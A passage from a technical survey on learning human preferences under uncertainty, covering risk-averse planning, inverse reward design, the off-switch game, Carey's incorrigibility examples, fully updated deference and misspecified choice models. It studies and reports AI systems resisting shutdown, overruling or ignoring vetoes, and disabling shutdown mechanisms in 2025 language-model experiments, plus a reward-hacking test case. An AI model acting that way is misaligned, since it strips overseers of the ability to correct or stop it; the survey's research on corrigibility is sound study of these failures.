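| Best worst case in the 95% region | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Smallest maximum regret in the 95% region | 2.08 | −0.17 |

The first four rules give doses within or at the edge of the rated range. Minimax regret gives a dose of about 2.1, which is worse than applying nothing. Some utility functions in the region assign dose 3 a very high utility, so a planner who applied 0.75 might miss out on up to 19 units. Minimax regret gives this possible loss the same weight as the possible harm from too much fertiliser, which produces a compromise dose. Regret is therefore a risky criterion when the samples differ greatly on an untested option.

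Without the 95% limit, the worst-case rule's choice would depend on how many samples the planner drew. A normal distribution has no lowest value, so a longer chain keeps producing more extreme utility functions. With about a thousand samples, the planner would typically choose a dose near 0.73, but with ten million it would almost certainly apply nothing. A quantile or conditional value at risk converges as the number of samples grows.

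Caution lowers utility by 0.06 in this example because the average happens to be exactly right, which it usually won't be with only ten ratings. If many planners each collected their own ten ratings, about 30% of those who maximised the average would apply dose 3, compared with about 1.5% of those who maximised the 5% quantile. The mean true utility would be about −0.4 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. The posterior mean is still best on average over all the utility functions the prior allows, and a flat prior includes many under which dose 3 is excellent.

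The same cautious rule fails in class L, which contains only straight lines. After ten ratings of doses from 0 to 1, a posterior centred on the best-fitting slope of 1.25 has a standard deviation of 0.27, so the 5% quantile for dose d is about 0.80d. This is highest at dose 3, where the planner expects a utility of at least 2.4 with 95% probability but gets −3. Maximising the worst case over the 95% region and minimising the maximum regret also lead to dose 3, because every line in the region ranks it highest. To avoid dose 3, the planner would have to base its choice on the most pessimistic 1 in 400,000 samples. Some plausible curves in class Q turn down after dose 1, but a line with a positive slope keeps rising. Caution helps only if some sampled utility function gives the dangerous dose a low utility. Simeone notes that the choice of model class biases any decision that relies on it.

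### Scale

Risk-averse rules compare an action's utility under one sample with its utility under another. The samples therefore need a common scale, or one with inflated numbers could determine the worst case. Ratings provide this scale if the expert uses the numbers consistently, but choices alone do not because they leave the size of the utilities undetermined.

Brown and colleagues rescale every sampled set of weights so that their squares add up to 1. This stops any sample from dominating just because its weights are large, but the result depends on the units of the features. Measuring a distance in metres instead of kilometres changes its weight by a factor of a thousand, which changes how much the rescaling shrinks the other weights.

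Philosophers face a similar problem when they compare utilities between people or compare moral theories that value actions on different scales. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes methods that rescale each function by the gap between its highest and lowest values, or between its highest value and its mean. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that rescaling every function to the same variance is the most plausible way to give each person or theory an equal say.

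These methods can lead to different decisions, and the expert's data cannot determine which method is right. Suppose a planner has four options and two candidate utility functions. The first has a probability of 48% and values only option A. The second has a probability of 52% and values only B and C, equally. If the planner scales both functions to run from 0 to 1, B has an average utility of 0.52 and A has 0.48, so the planner chooses B. If the planner instead scales both to a variance of 1, the first function grows more because it has only one valued option and therefore a smaller variance to begin with. A then scores 1.11 and B scores 1.04, so the planner chooses A.

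### The zero point

Choices also don't determine the zero point of each utility function, so a planner could add a different constant to each sample. This doesn't affect the average rule, because every option gains the same amount on average. It doesn't affect minimax regret either, because the constant cancels within each sample. But it can change how options rank by worst case, quantile or conditional value at risk.

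Suppose option A is 5 better than option B in nine samples out of ten and 1 worse in the tenth. If the planner sets the utility of B to zero in every sample, the worst case for A is −1, so the planner chooses B. If it sets A to zero instead, the worst case for B is −5, so it chooses A. An option with the same utility in every sample looks safe, regardless of what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of example to argue that rewards need a reference point.

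In the fertiliser example, both formulas set the utility of dose 0 to zero, so the cautious planner measures every dose against applying nothing. The planner could instead measure the gain or loss relative to another dose. With the same class Q posterior and the same 5% quantile, the baseline determines the choice:

| Baseline | Dose the planner chooses | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dose 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
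| Dose 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dose 3 | 3 | −3 |

A baseline works well if the planner has independent reasons to consider it safe. If the farm already applied dose 3 and the planner used that as the baseline, any change would look risky, and the rule would keep the most harmful dose in use.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied risk-averse planning to a hand-written reward function. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers it to drive on dirt instead of grass. The engineer's reward function works on this terrain, but the robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered. A robot that follows the reward function literally may drive through the lava.

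To learn what the engineer wants from the written reward function, or proxy, their method assumes that the engineer tends to write a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If θ̃ is the proxy and θ is the true set of weights, the probability of the proxy is

P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β θ · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature that a robot would collect in the training environment if it pursued the proxy, so θ · φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour. The parameter β is how reliably the engineer picks a good proxy. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over θ.

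The training environment contains no lava, so the lava feature in φ̃ is zero whatever proxy the engineer writes. The true weight on lava therefore does not affect the formula's value, and if the priors on the weights are independent, the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. Some samples make lava attractive and others make it terrible. The written proxy may give lava a weight of zero, and a robot that followed it literally would be indifferent to lava.

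The likelihood's denominator is a sum over proxies, and computing each term requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first estimates the sum from a random sample of proxies. The second replaces it with a sum over possible paths, which is equivalent to treating the proxy's behaviour in training as β expert demonstrations and applying inverse reinforcement learning.

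They tested both approximations in Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. There were four versions:

- **Side effects:** the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava, but the training map contained no lava.
- **Reward hacking:** two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
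- **Raw observations:** the robot saw 50 numbers for each square, with no feature for lava. A linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares supplied the proxy.
- **Classifier:** the robot saw the same kind of observations, but a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy used those labels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. Robots that combined inverse reward design with risk-averse planning entered it less often than robots that followed the proxy literally, and they avoided it reliably in the first two versions. The results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every method because the classifier often misclassified at least one lava square as the target. The robot had to estimate its uncertainty after these errors had been introduced.

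The robot could avoid lava without a lava feature because the 50 raw numbers still distinguished lava from other terrain. The model class therefore included weighted sums of those numbers that penalised lava and explained the proxy just as well as utility functions that did not penalise it.

Lavaland is a favourable test for caution, however, because the only new terrain was dangerous and the score counted only encounters with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good new terrain, such as a giant pot of gold. They also do not expect the method to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw each terrain only as a colour made of red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three probably could not represent what the engineer wanted. They add that real designers may make systematic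 mistakes that the paper's model of the engineer does not allow for.

### One worst case for the whole path, or one for every step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of applying the worst-case rule to a path. A robot can find the single sample that gives the whole path its lowest total reward, or it can find the worst sample separately at every step and add up the results:

- whole path: min over i of Σₜ R(sₜ; θ⁽ⁱ⁾)
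- every step: Σₜ min over i of R(sₜ; θ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here sₜ is the state at step t. Suppose a path crosses one square of moss and one of gravel. One sample gives moss 5 and gravel −5, and the other gives the reverse. The path's total is 0 under both samples, so its worst case is 0. But taking the worst case at each step and then adding gives −10, which isn't the path's total under either sample.

In their preliminary comparison, the more pessimistic method was nevertheless substantially more robust. They suggest that this was because their samples only approximated the posterior. A robot that judges a path by its total reward needs a single sample that gives low rewards to every dangerous terrain on the path to rule it out. When the robot checks each step separately, the low rewards can come from different samples. The advantage may therefore be due more to poor sampling than to the rule being better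 in principle. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies a risk measure at every step, though to uncertainty about the environment's parameters in general. Regan and Boutilier avoid calculating regret step by step because an adversary who could choose a new reward function at each step would have too much power.

The Lavaland comparison also tested three baselines for measuring the robot's rewards: its starting position, the average behaviour that the proxy produced in training, and the rewards available across all possible paths. With the starting position as the baseline, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The training baseline makes it try to match what it would have done in training, and this worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity between training and test maps, which meant that a familiar kind of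 path was usually still available. They expect the best baseline to depend on the situation.

### Balancing the average against the worst cases

A robot that considers only bad outcomes may do nothing useful. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Their method, Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning, instead maximises

λ × (average reward over the samples) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk)

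At λ = 1 the rule maximises the average, and at λ = 0 it uses only the worst share of the samples. The designer chooses λ, and could reasonably choose a lower value for a car than for a robot vacuum cleaner.

Their first experiment concerned machines that become more likely to suffer expensive damage as they age. An operator could replace parts at a known type of cost or do nothing, which was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and calculated the conditional value at risk over the worst 1%. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaced parts. At λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two stages before that. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst outcomes and made the average only slightly worse.

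The cautious policy randomised in the middle stages because randomising can protect against uncertainty about rewards. Suppose one action is worth 10 under the first sample and 0 under the second, and another action has the opposite values. Each has a worst case of 0, but choosing between them with a coin toss gives an expected reward of 5 under both samples. A planner that maximises the average reward across samples never needs to randomise.

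In the second experiment, a robot saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red squares. The expert stayed on white squares and headed for the exit, but the demonstration did not show how bad red squares were or what to do in the top right corner. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, used the worst 5%, and compared two baselines at λ = 0. When the robot maximised its own total reward in the worst cases, it took a short cut through one red square, because white squares were probably bad too and a longer route crossed more of them. When it maximised its reward minus the expert's, it avoided red squares altogether, because the expert had avoided them and the robot would have earned much less than the expert by entering one under samples that heavily penalised red.

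The method is fast enough for larger problems if the environment's dynamics are known. Solving a grid of 3,600 squares took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the posterior. Brown and colleagues warn that the method does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against uncertainty in what the robot has learned.

Javed and colleagues extended the approach to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. They trained a simulated robot arm on five comparisons between demonstrations, and none of the demonstrations entered a region whose value was uncertain. In the tests, this region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. Across the sampled reward functions, the weight on entering the region ranged from −1 to 1. The posterior mean and the maximum-likelihood estimate both happened to be positive.

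| What the arm maximised | Average steps in the uncertain region | Average steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Posterior-mean reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| λ = 0.15, worst 10% of samples | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The second and third rows infer the posterior in the same way, so the comparison isolates the decision rule better than the Lavaland experiment does. The cautious arm avoided the region without spending less time at the target. But each result averages only three training runs, and the variation was large. For the posterior mean, the number of steps in the uncertain region had a standard deviation of 35. The formula also included a feature for the region. If Javed and colleagues had left that feature out, the region would have been neutral under every sample, and nothing would have led the cautious arm to avoid it.

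In the task with the short cut through grass, training became unstable when λ was close to zero, and the most cautious setting, λ = 0, did worse than λ = 0.2 both on average and in the bad cases. Javed and colleagues think this happened because training focused too heavily on a few bad cases.

### Preferences that vary between people

The samples in these experiments represent uncertainty about one person's preferences, which more data can reduce. A planner may also face many people whose preferences differ. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) studies a ride-sharing company that assigns drivers to passengers. Drivers choose their own routes, so the company cannot be sure when they will arrive. The method fits a distribution of preferences by maximum likelihood, using features of the roads and the share of drivers who take each one. It does not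 produce a posterior over the parameters of that distribution.

In a simulation by Hudson and colleagues, the company drew possible preferences from the fitted distribution, predicted which routes drivers would take, and chose the assignment with the lowest average cost in the worst 5% of cases. The researchers then measured post-decision surprise, the squared difference between the expected cost under the fitted distribution and the expected cost under the true one. Their method reduced average surprise by a factor of 2.4 to 114 compared with a planner that knew the drivers' true average preferences but ignored how they varied, and by a factor of 1.6 to 25 compared with leading risk-averse alternatives. Because surprise is a squared difference, a 114-fold reduction means the typical error shrank about 11-fold.

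The risk-averse alternatives mostly erred toward caution, with drivers often arriving earlier than expected but rarely later. Some of these methods did worse with more data. Hudson and colleagues suspect that the fitted models had learned to treat expensive roads as predictable and cheap roads as unpredictable, when in the simulation roads with higher average costs usually had more variable costs. Applying the same risk-averse rule to a better distribution produced much less surprise. Low surprise means that the company can predict its costs accurately, but those costs may still be high.

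## When the system should ask or defer to the expert

Risk-averse rules take the posterior as given and look for an action that performs acceptably across its samples. A planner can often consult the expert first, for example by asking another question or by proposing an action and waiting for a veto. It uses the same posterior to decide whether consulting the expert is worthwhile, so a wrong model class can lead it to ask too little.

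### What an answer is worth

A planner who acts now gets the highest expected utility under the current posterior. A planner who asks first gets a new posterior for each possible answer e, and then picks the best action under that. The value of the question is the difference:

Σ_e P(e) × max over x of E[U(x) | e] − max over x of E[U(x)]

If the same action is best after every answer that the planner considers possible, the two terms are equal and the question has no value. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, the value is never negative. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, lists the main conditions: asking does not itself reduce utility, and the planner maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule.

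Suppose a planner uses class Q and has ten ratings of doses from 0 to 1, which give a posterior mean of 1.33d − 0.33d². Dose 2 looks best, with an expected utility of 1.33, but its true utility is 0. Dose 3 has an expected utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.6, and the planner could ask the agronomist whether it is better than nothing. The planner would apply dose 3 if the answer were yes, but a no would change the posterior mean to about 2.23d − 1.55d² and lead the planner to apply dose 0.72. Because either answer would change the dose, the planner expects asking to raise utility by about 3.4. An honest agronomist would answer no, and dose 0.72 has a true utility of 0.92.

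A planner who uses class L and has 100 ratings from the same range would change course only if the estimated slope fell below zero. A single rating of dose 3 would have to be about −14 or lower to push the slope that far. If the planner asked anyway and the agronomist answered −3, the slope would fall from 1.25 to 0.77 and dose 3 would still look best. The planner would need to hear −3 five times before rejecting dose 3, because under the formula such a rating can only be noise.

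### The value of a veto

A veto works differently from a rating because it stops the action whatever the planner concludes from it. Suppose the planner proposes an action with unknown utility U, and the expert allows it if U is positive and otherwise blocks it, which gives a utility of 0. If the planner's posterior for U is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then U = m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The action goes ahead when Z is greater than −m/s, so the expected utility of proposing it is

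E[max(U, 0)] = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ is its density. The first term is the mean multiplied by the probability that the expert allows the action. The second term arises because the expert allows the action when U is high and blocks it when U is low. Acting at once is worth m, so when m is positive the veto adds sφ(m/s) − mΦ(−m/s).

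The two planners get very different results for dose 3:

| | Class L, 100 ratings | Class Q, 10 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of the utility | 3.75 | 1 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.26 | 9.6 |
| Expected utility with a veto | 3.75 | 4.3 |
| Expected gain from the veto | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 3.3 |
| True gain from the veto | 3 | 3 |

The agronomist would block dose 3 in both cases and prevent a loss of 3. The class Q planner slightly overestimates this benefit, while the class L planner would skip the veto if it had any cost.

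A veto can also lead a planner to propose riskier actions. If the class Q planner has to act at once, it ranks dose 2 above dose 3. With a veto in place, proposing dose 2 is worth 2.2 and proposing dose 3 is worth 4.3, because the planner expects the agronomist to block dose 3 if it is harmful. A risk-averse rule would recommend the opposite, and proposing dose 3 is safe only if the expert can recognise a bad proposal.

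### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) uses this reasoning to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. It can switch itself off, act at once (which may involve disabling its off switch), or announce its planned action and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

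Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A planner that maximises expected utility with a linear formula can rely on the posterior mean alone only if it cannot learn anything more before acting. When an off switch is available, the spread of the posterior matters even to a risk-neutral planner.

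Neth illustrates the theorem with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes that her utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice accepts with 60% probability, and her average utility when she accepts is 30, so asking has an expected utility of 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the expected utility is 40 for booking at once and 40.5 for asking.

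Neth then supposes that Rob might mishear the answer. In the first case, asking is still worthwhile unless Rob mishears more than about 31% of answers, but in the second, booking at once is better if he mishears just over 1%. Neth also points out that planners who give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead them. A designer who adopts a risk-averse rule therefore can't assume that Good's theorem applies.

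People also make mistakes about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person follow the Boltzmann formula, which allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). If the robot's belief about U is normal, the gain from waiting is

s² × E[π′(U)] − |m| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

where π′ is the slope of π. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

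With β = 1, the class Q planner's expected gain from proposing dose 3 and waiting is still about 3.3. The class L planner now has an expected loss of about 0.09 from doing the same, because any veto would be a mistake under its model. It therefore applies dose 3 without asking, although the agronomist would have vetoed it with 95% probability.

Real questions also take up the expert's time. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a system that asks gains the value of the person's correction minus the costs of asking and of checking. If the person approves without checking, the system gets no correction but still incurs the cost of asking.

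A designer could make a robot ask more often by exaggerating its uncertainty, but doing so reduced average utility in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Average utility was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior, and the loss from extra uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Systems that use a point estimate

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines a version of the game in which the robot learns from the person's choices. The robot can carry out a new option, keep the status quo or defer to the person.

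Suppose the robot is certain that the two options have utilities μ₁ and μ₂. If the person sometimes errs and picks the first option with probability p, deferring has expected utility pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂. This average is lower than the better option's utility unless the two are equal, so the robot does not defer. If the person never errs, deferring is as good as choosing the better option, but it becomes worse if communicating reduces utility at all. An uncertain robot always does best to defer to a person who never errs, provided that communicating does not reduce utility. If the person sometimes errs, the decision depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's error rate, as in the veto calculation.

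Benavoli and colleagues checked these results in 1,000 simulations. In each one they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and generated 30 noisy comparisons from it. They then computed the robot's decision under four treatments of the posterior:

- the MAP estimate alone, with no uncertainty
- a Laplace approximation
- expectation propagation, which fits a normal distribution by matching means and covariances
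- samples from the exact posterior, which is skewed

The robot with the MAP estimate never deferred, as the proof predicts. The other three made similar decisions, and the robot with the exact posterior came closest to the best ones. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that it is better to be approximately Bayesian than to ignore uncertainty. Their robot fitted the same kind of model that had generated the utilities, so these simulations test approximations to a well-specified posterior. The class L planner has an exact posterior with some uncertainty, but still calculates almost no benefit from deferring.

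### Carey's counterexamples

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes robots that ignore shutdown commands because of a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, one action has a true reward of 2 − 52θ and the other a reward of 1. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which.

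There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ as the reward for the first action. This is greater than 1 for both values of θ, so the faulty robot takes the first action whatever the person orders. If θ is 1, the true reward is −50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the expected reward is negative.

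Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but neither value makes shutting down the better choice. The class L planner is in the same position, because every plausible slope favours dose 3. Carey points out that the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and those of Milli and colleagues on obedience, assume the robot has the correct posterior.

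Carey then tried several ways of repairing the shutdown command:

| Shutdown mechanism | Can the person expect a positive reward? |
|---|---|
| The programmers hard-code obedience to the command | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid situations where the command works | No |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | No, because a working robot shuts down too |
| The robot gets what it would have earned by continuing, and avoiding the command costs it a little | Yes |
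| The same, but avoiding the command benefits it a little | No |

The example shows that uncertainty about θ does not protect against an error that the robot considers impossible. Its probabilities and rewards are invented, so it does not show how often such failures would occur. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when other parts of the system have failed, so the button should not depend on those parts being correct. Carey recommends a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

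### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with a correct posterior may stop deferring once it has nothing left to learn from the person. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on LessWrong, turns this into a general objection. A system that is uncertain about its goal may accept shutdown because people know more about the goal and will pursue it better. But it would often do better to stay on, work out the goal by observing people, and then pursue it without them. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and behaves as if it had a fixed utility function. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist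 shutdown even before it has finished learning.

Resistance would do less harm if the system ended up with the right utility function, but under misspecification it ends up with θ*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, describes a hypothetical system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it to shut down because they know the colour and it does not, so it asks them for the colour and then carries on.

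The fertiliser example is less extreme. Suppose the class L planner can overrule a veto and treats it only as evidence, with β = 1. One veto of dose 3 lowers the estimated slope from 1.25 to about 1.23. The agronomist would have to veto dose 3 about 111 times in a row before the planner stopped favouring it.

One option discussed in the LessWrong article is to make the system believe that it cannot learn the goal by observing people. That belief also removes its reason to defer, because accepting shutdown helps only if what people do is related to the true goal. A system that knows about this relationship can usually use it to learn about the goal.

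### Keeping the prior broad

In the 2022 post, Russell replies that the system starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, and that it would let itself be switched off for the reasons given in the original paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that if the system's way of learning from people gives it the wrong utility function, it will still prefer pursuing that function to being shut down. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the prior includes the true utility function.

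A broad prior can make the veto much more valuable if it allows for errors in the formula. Suppose the class L planner assigns a 1% probability to its formula being wrong, in which case the utility of dose 3 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The veto is then worth about 0.04 instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, so the planner will ask if asking lowers utility by less than that. A flat prior on the slope doesn't have this effect, because every slope still gives a straight line.

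Allowing for every possible error is much harder. Carey argues that a system would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would have to use approximations, which could contain errors of their own.

### Deference as a rule

Designers can also require the system to defer regardless of what its posterior implies. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers their usefulness only to break ties. They prefer this to a fixed bonus for complying, because a system with enough tasks could gain more by continuing than from any fixed bonus. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also makes deference a separate value, and its guarantee holds regardless of how information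 is divided between the person and the system. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach does not require the system to be uncertain about preferences.

Benavoli and colleagues leave how to implement such a utility to future work. Writing the rule as an instruction may not be enough. They describe 2025 experiments in which several language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's requests. Another possibility is to train models to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with the idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference a stable trait.

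A system that always defers can still be useless. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that neither accepting human control nor producing good outcomes implies the other. If a rule forced the class L planner to propose every dose and obey every veto, it would propose dose 3 and the agronomist would block it, leaving the field unharmed but unfertilised. After about 111 vetoes, the planner would conclude that the slope was negative and stop proposing fertiliser.

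## Errors in the model of how the expert chooses

The planner interprets the expert's ratings, choices and vetoes through a choice model, so the data constrain only the combination of the utility function and the assumed way of choosing. If two combinations give the same probability to everything the expert might do, no amount of data will separate them. For example, an agronomist with utility 2d − d² and a positive β, who tends to pick the better dose, behaves exactly like one with utility d² − 2d and the opposite β, who tends to pick the worse one. The Boltzmann formula depends on the product of β and the utility, which stays the same when both change sign. The second agronomist is implausible, but only the assumption that β is positive rules them out.

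Subtler errors can distort the estimated weights θ without worsening the fit. Suppose the agronomist compares doses with applying nothing, at β = 1, and favours applying nothing because it is the default, as if it were worth 1 more than it is. The agronomist then picks dose 1 over nothing 50% of the time and dose 2 over nothing 27% of the time. A planner who uses class Q and doesn't account for default bias will find that 0.5d − 0.5d² reproduces both percentages exactly. That curve peaks at dose 0.5, half of what the agronomist wants, even though class Q contains the right utility function.

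### Good predictions, wrong values

In a post for the Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe how an algorithm can misjudge what a person could have done, what they knew, or what they were planning. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, an algorithm that assumes full knowledge would infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if someone keeps forgetting a password, an algorithm might infer that they enjoy resetting it.

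Steinhardt and Evans give an example about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the algorithm has to infer R, the value she places on finishing. A consistent planner would work on the first day or not at all, so each day of waiting counts as evidence that R is small. Steinhardt and Evans first ran Bayesian inference with a model that allowed only for random errors. After six days, it assigned very high probability to Alice not caring enough about the task to do it. When she finished on day nine, the posterior mean of R went back to roughly its prior value, because the model could only explain the whole sequence as noise. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting (the tendency to give immediate effort disproportionate weight), never assigned high probability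 to her not caring.

On day six, the first model would have correctly predicted that Alice would wait again on day seven. A wrong explanation can predict better than the right one for a long time. If a person spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy dull work is right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few small mistakes about how the work leads to it could easily be right less often.

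Real behaviour may be richer than this, and how someone studies may reveal what they are studying for. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable. But they note that in the history of language modelling, models built on grammatical trees predicted the next word less well than models that ignored grammar, because grammatical structure, though real, mattered too rarely to improve the score.

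The dull-work model predicts that the person would ignore a short cut to the goal, so it would fail once one appeared. In Steinhardt and Evans's last example, even a new option like this would not count against the model. Bob smokes, like the person in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, and would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. The hypothesis that he values smoking therefore makes correct predictions even about hypothetical circumstances, and they argue that a standard algorithm would accept it even with unlimited data of this kind. People who doubt the hypothesis rely on what they know about addiction, which is not in the record of Bob's choices. An economist who defines preferences by choices would reply that Bob does value smoking. Observing more of his choices would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts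 as a value.

### Which errors leave the answer intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes about the expert are harmless. They treat a choice model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy, the probability of each action in each state. Call the assumed model f and the true one g. An expert with reward function R* produces the policy g(R*), and with unlimited data the algorithm settles on some reward function R′ for which

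f(R′) = g(R*)

The assumed model f is robust to g if every R′ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that inference with f would yield a reward function equivalent to R* if f were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out. The true reward function is always among the candidates, so the analysis covers errors in the choice model but not missing features.

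| Assumed choice model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The expert always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The maximum causal entropy model, a relative of Boltzmann choice, assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The Boltzmann row is encouraging because the expert's errors can have almost any pattern as long as the best action remains the most frequent. Alice fails that condition because on most days she is most likely to wait when she would do better to work.

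None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number that makes later rewards count for less, or to a wrong account of how actions change the situation. Suppose people must leave a room one step after they enter it, and a reward function gives 950 for entering and −1,000 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.95, the visit is worth 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so an algorithm that assumes 0.95 cannot distinguish this reward function from one that gives 0 for both. With a discount factor of 0.94, the visit is worth 10. If a person who discounts at 0.94 is indifferent to the room, the algorithm may still return the large rewards, and planning with them at 0.94 will keep sending people through the room. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand makes the error a thousand times larger but no easier to detect.

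The 2023 paper counted two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it did not distinguish slight errors from severe ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this with a distance that runs from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies identically, to 1, for those that rank them in opposite order. The results were worse than before, with no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 however small the error in the discount factor or in the model of the environment. For any choice model that varies continuously with the rewards, including Boltzmann choice, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can nearly reverse the inferred ranking. Only the parameter for randomness (β, or the weight in the entropy model) can be wrong without distorting the ranking. This fits the finding of Milli and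 colleagues that a maximum-likelihood robot behaves the same whatever precision its designer assumes.

The result about small changes in behaviour is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance between behaviours doesn't reflect the scale of the rewards. At β = 1, an expert who values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and an expert with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, but an expert this close to indifference loses only 0.01 from the reversal. The discount result is more serious because the loss there has no upper bound.

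### When small errors stay small

Two years earlier, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had asked a similar question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also begin with a negative result. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, there is an expert whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, yet the estimated θ is extremely far from the true one. In their example, the expert is a billion times more drawn to a narrow range of actions around the recorded one, but only if their θ is below 0.001. If the range is narrow enough, this bias barely changes the expert's overall behaviour, but it completely changes what one should infer about θ from the recorded action. Hong and colleagues consider such an expert contrived, since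 the bias has to be exactly where the data happen to fall.

Their main theorem excludes experts of this kind. It assumes that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward in θ everywhere, by at least some constant c. The error in the maximum-likelihood estimate then satisfies

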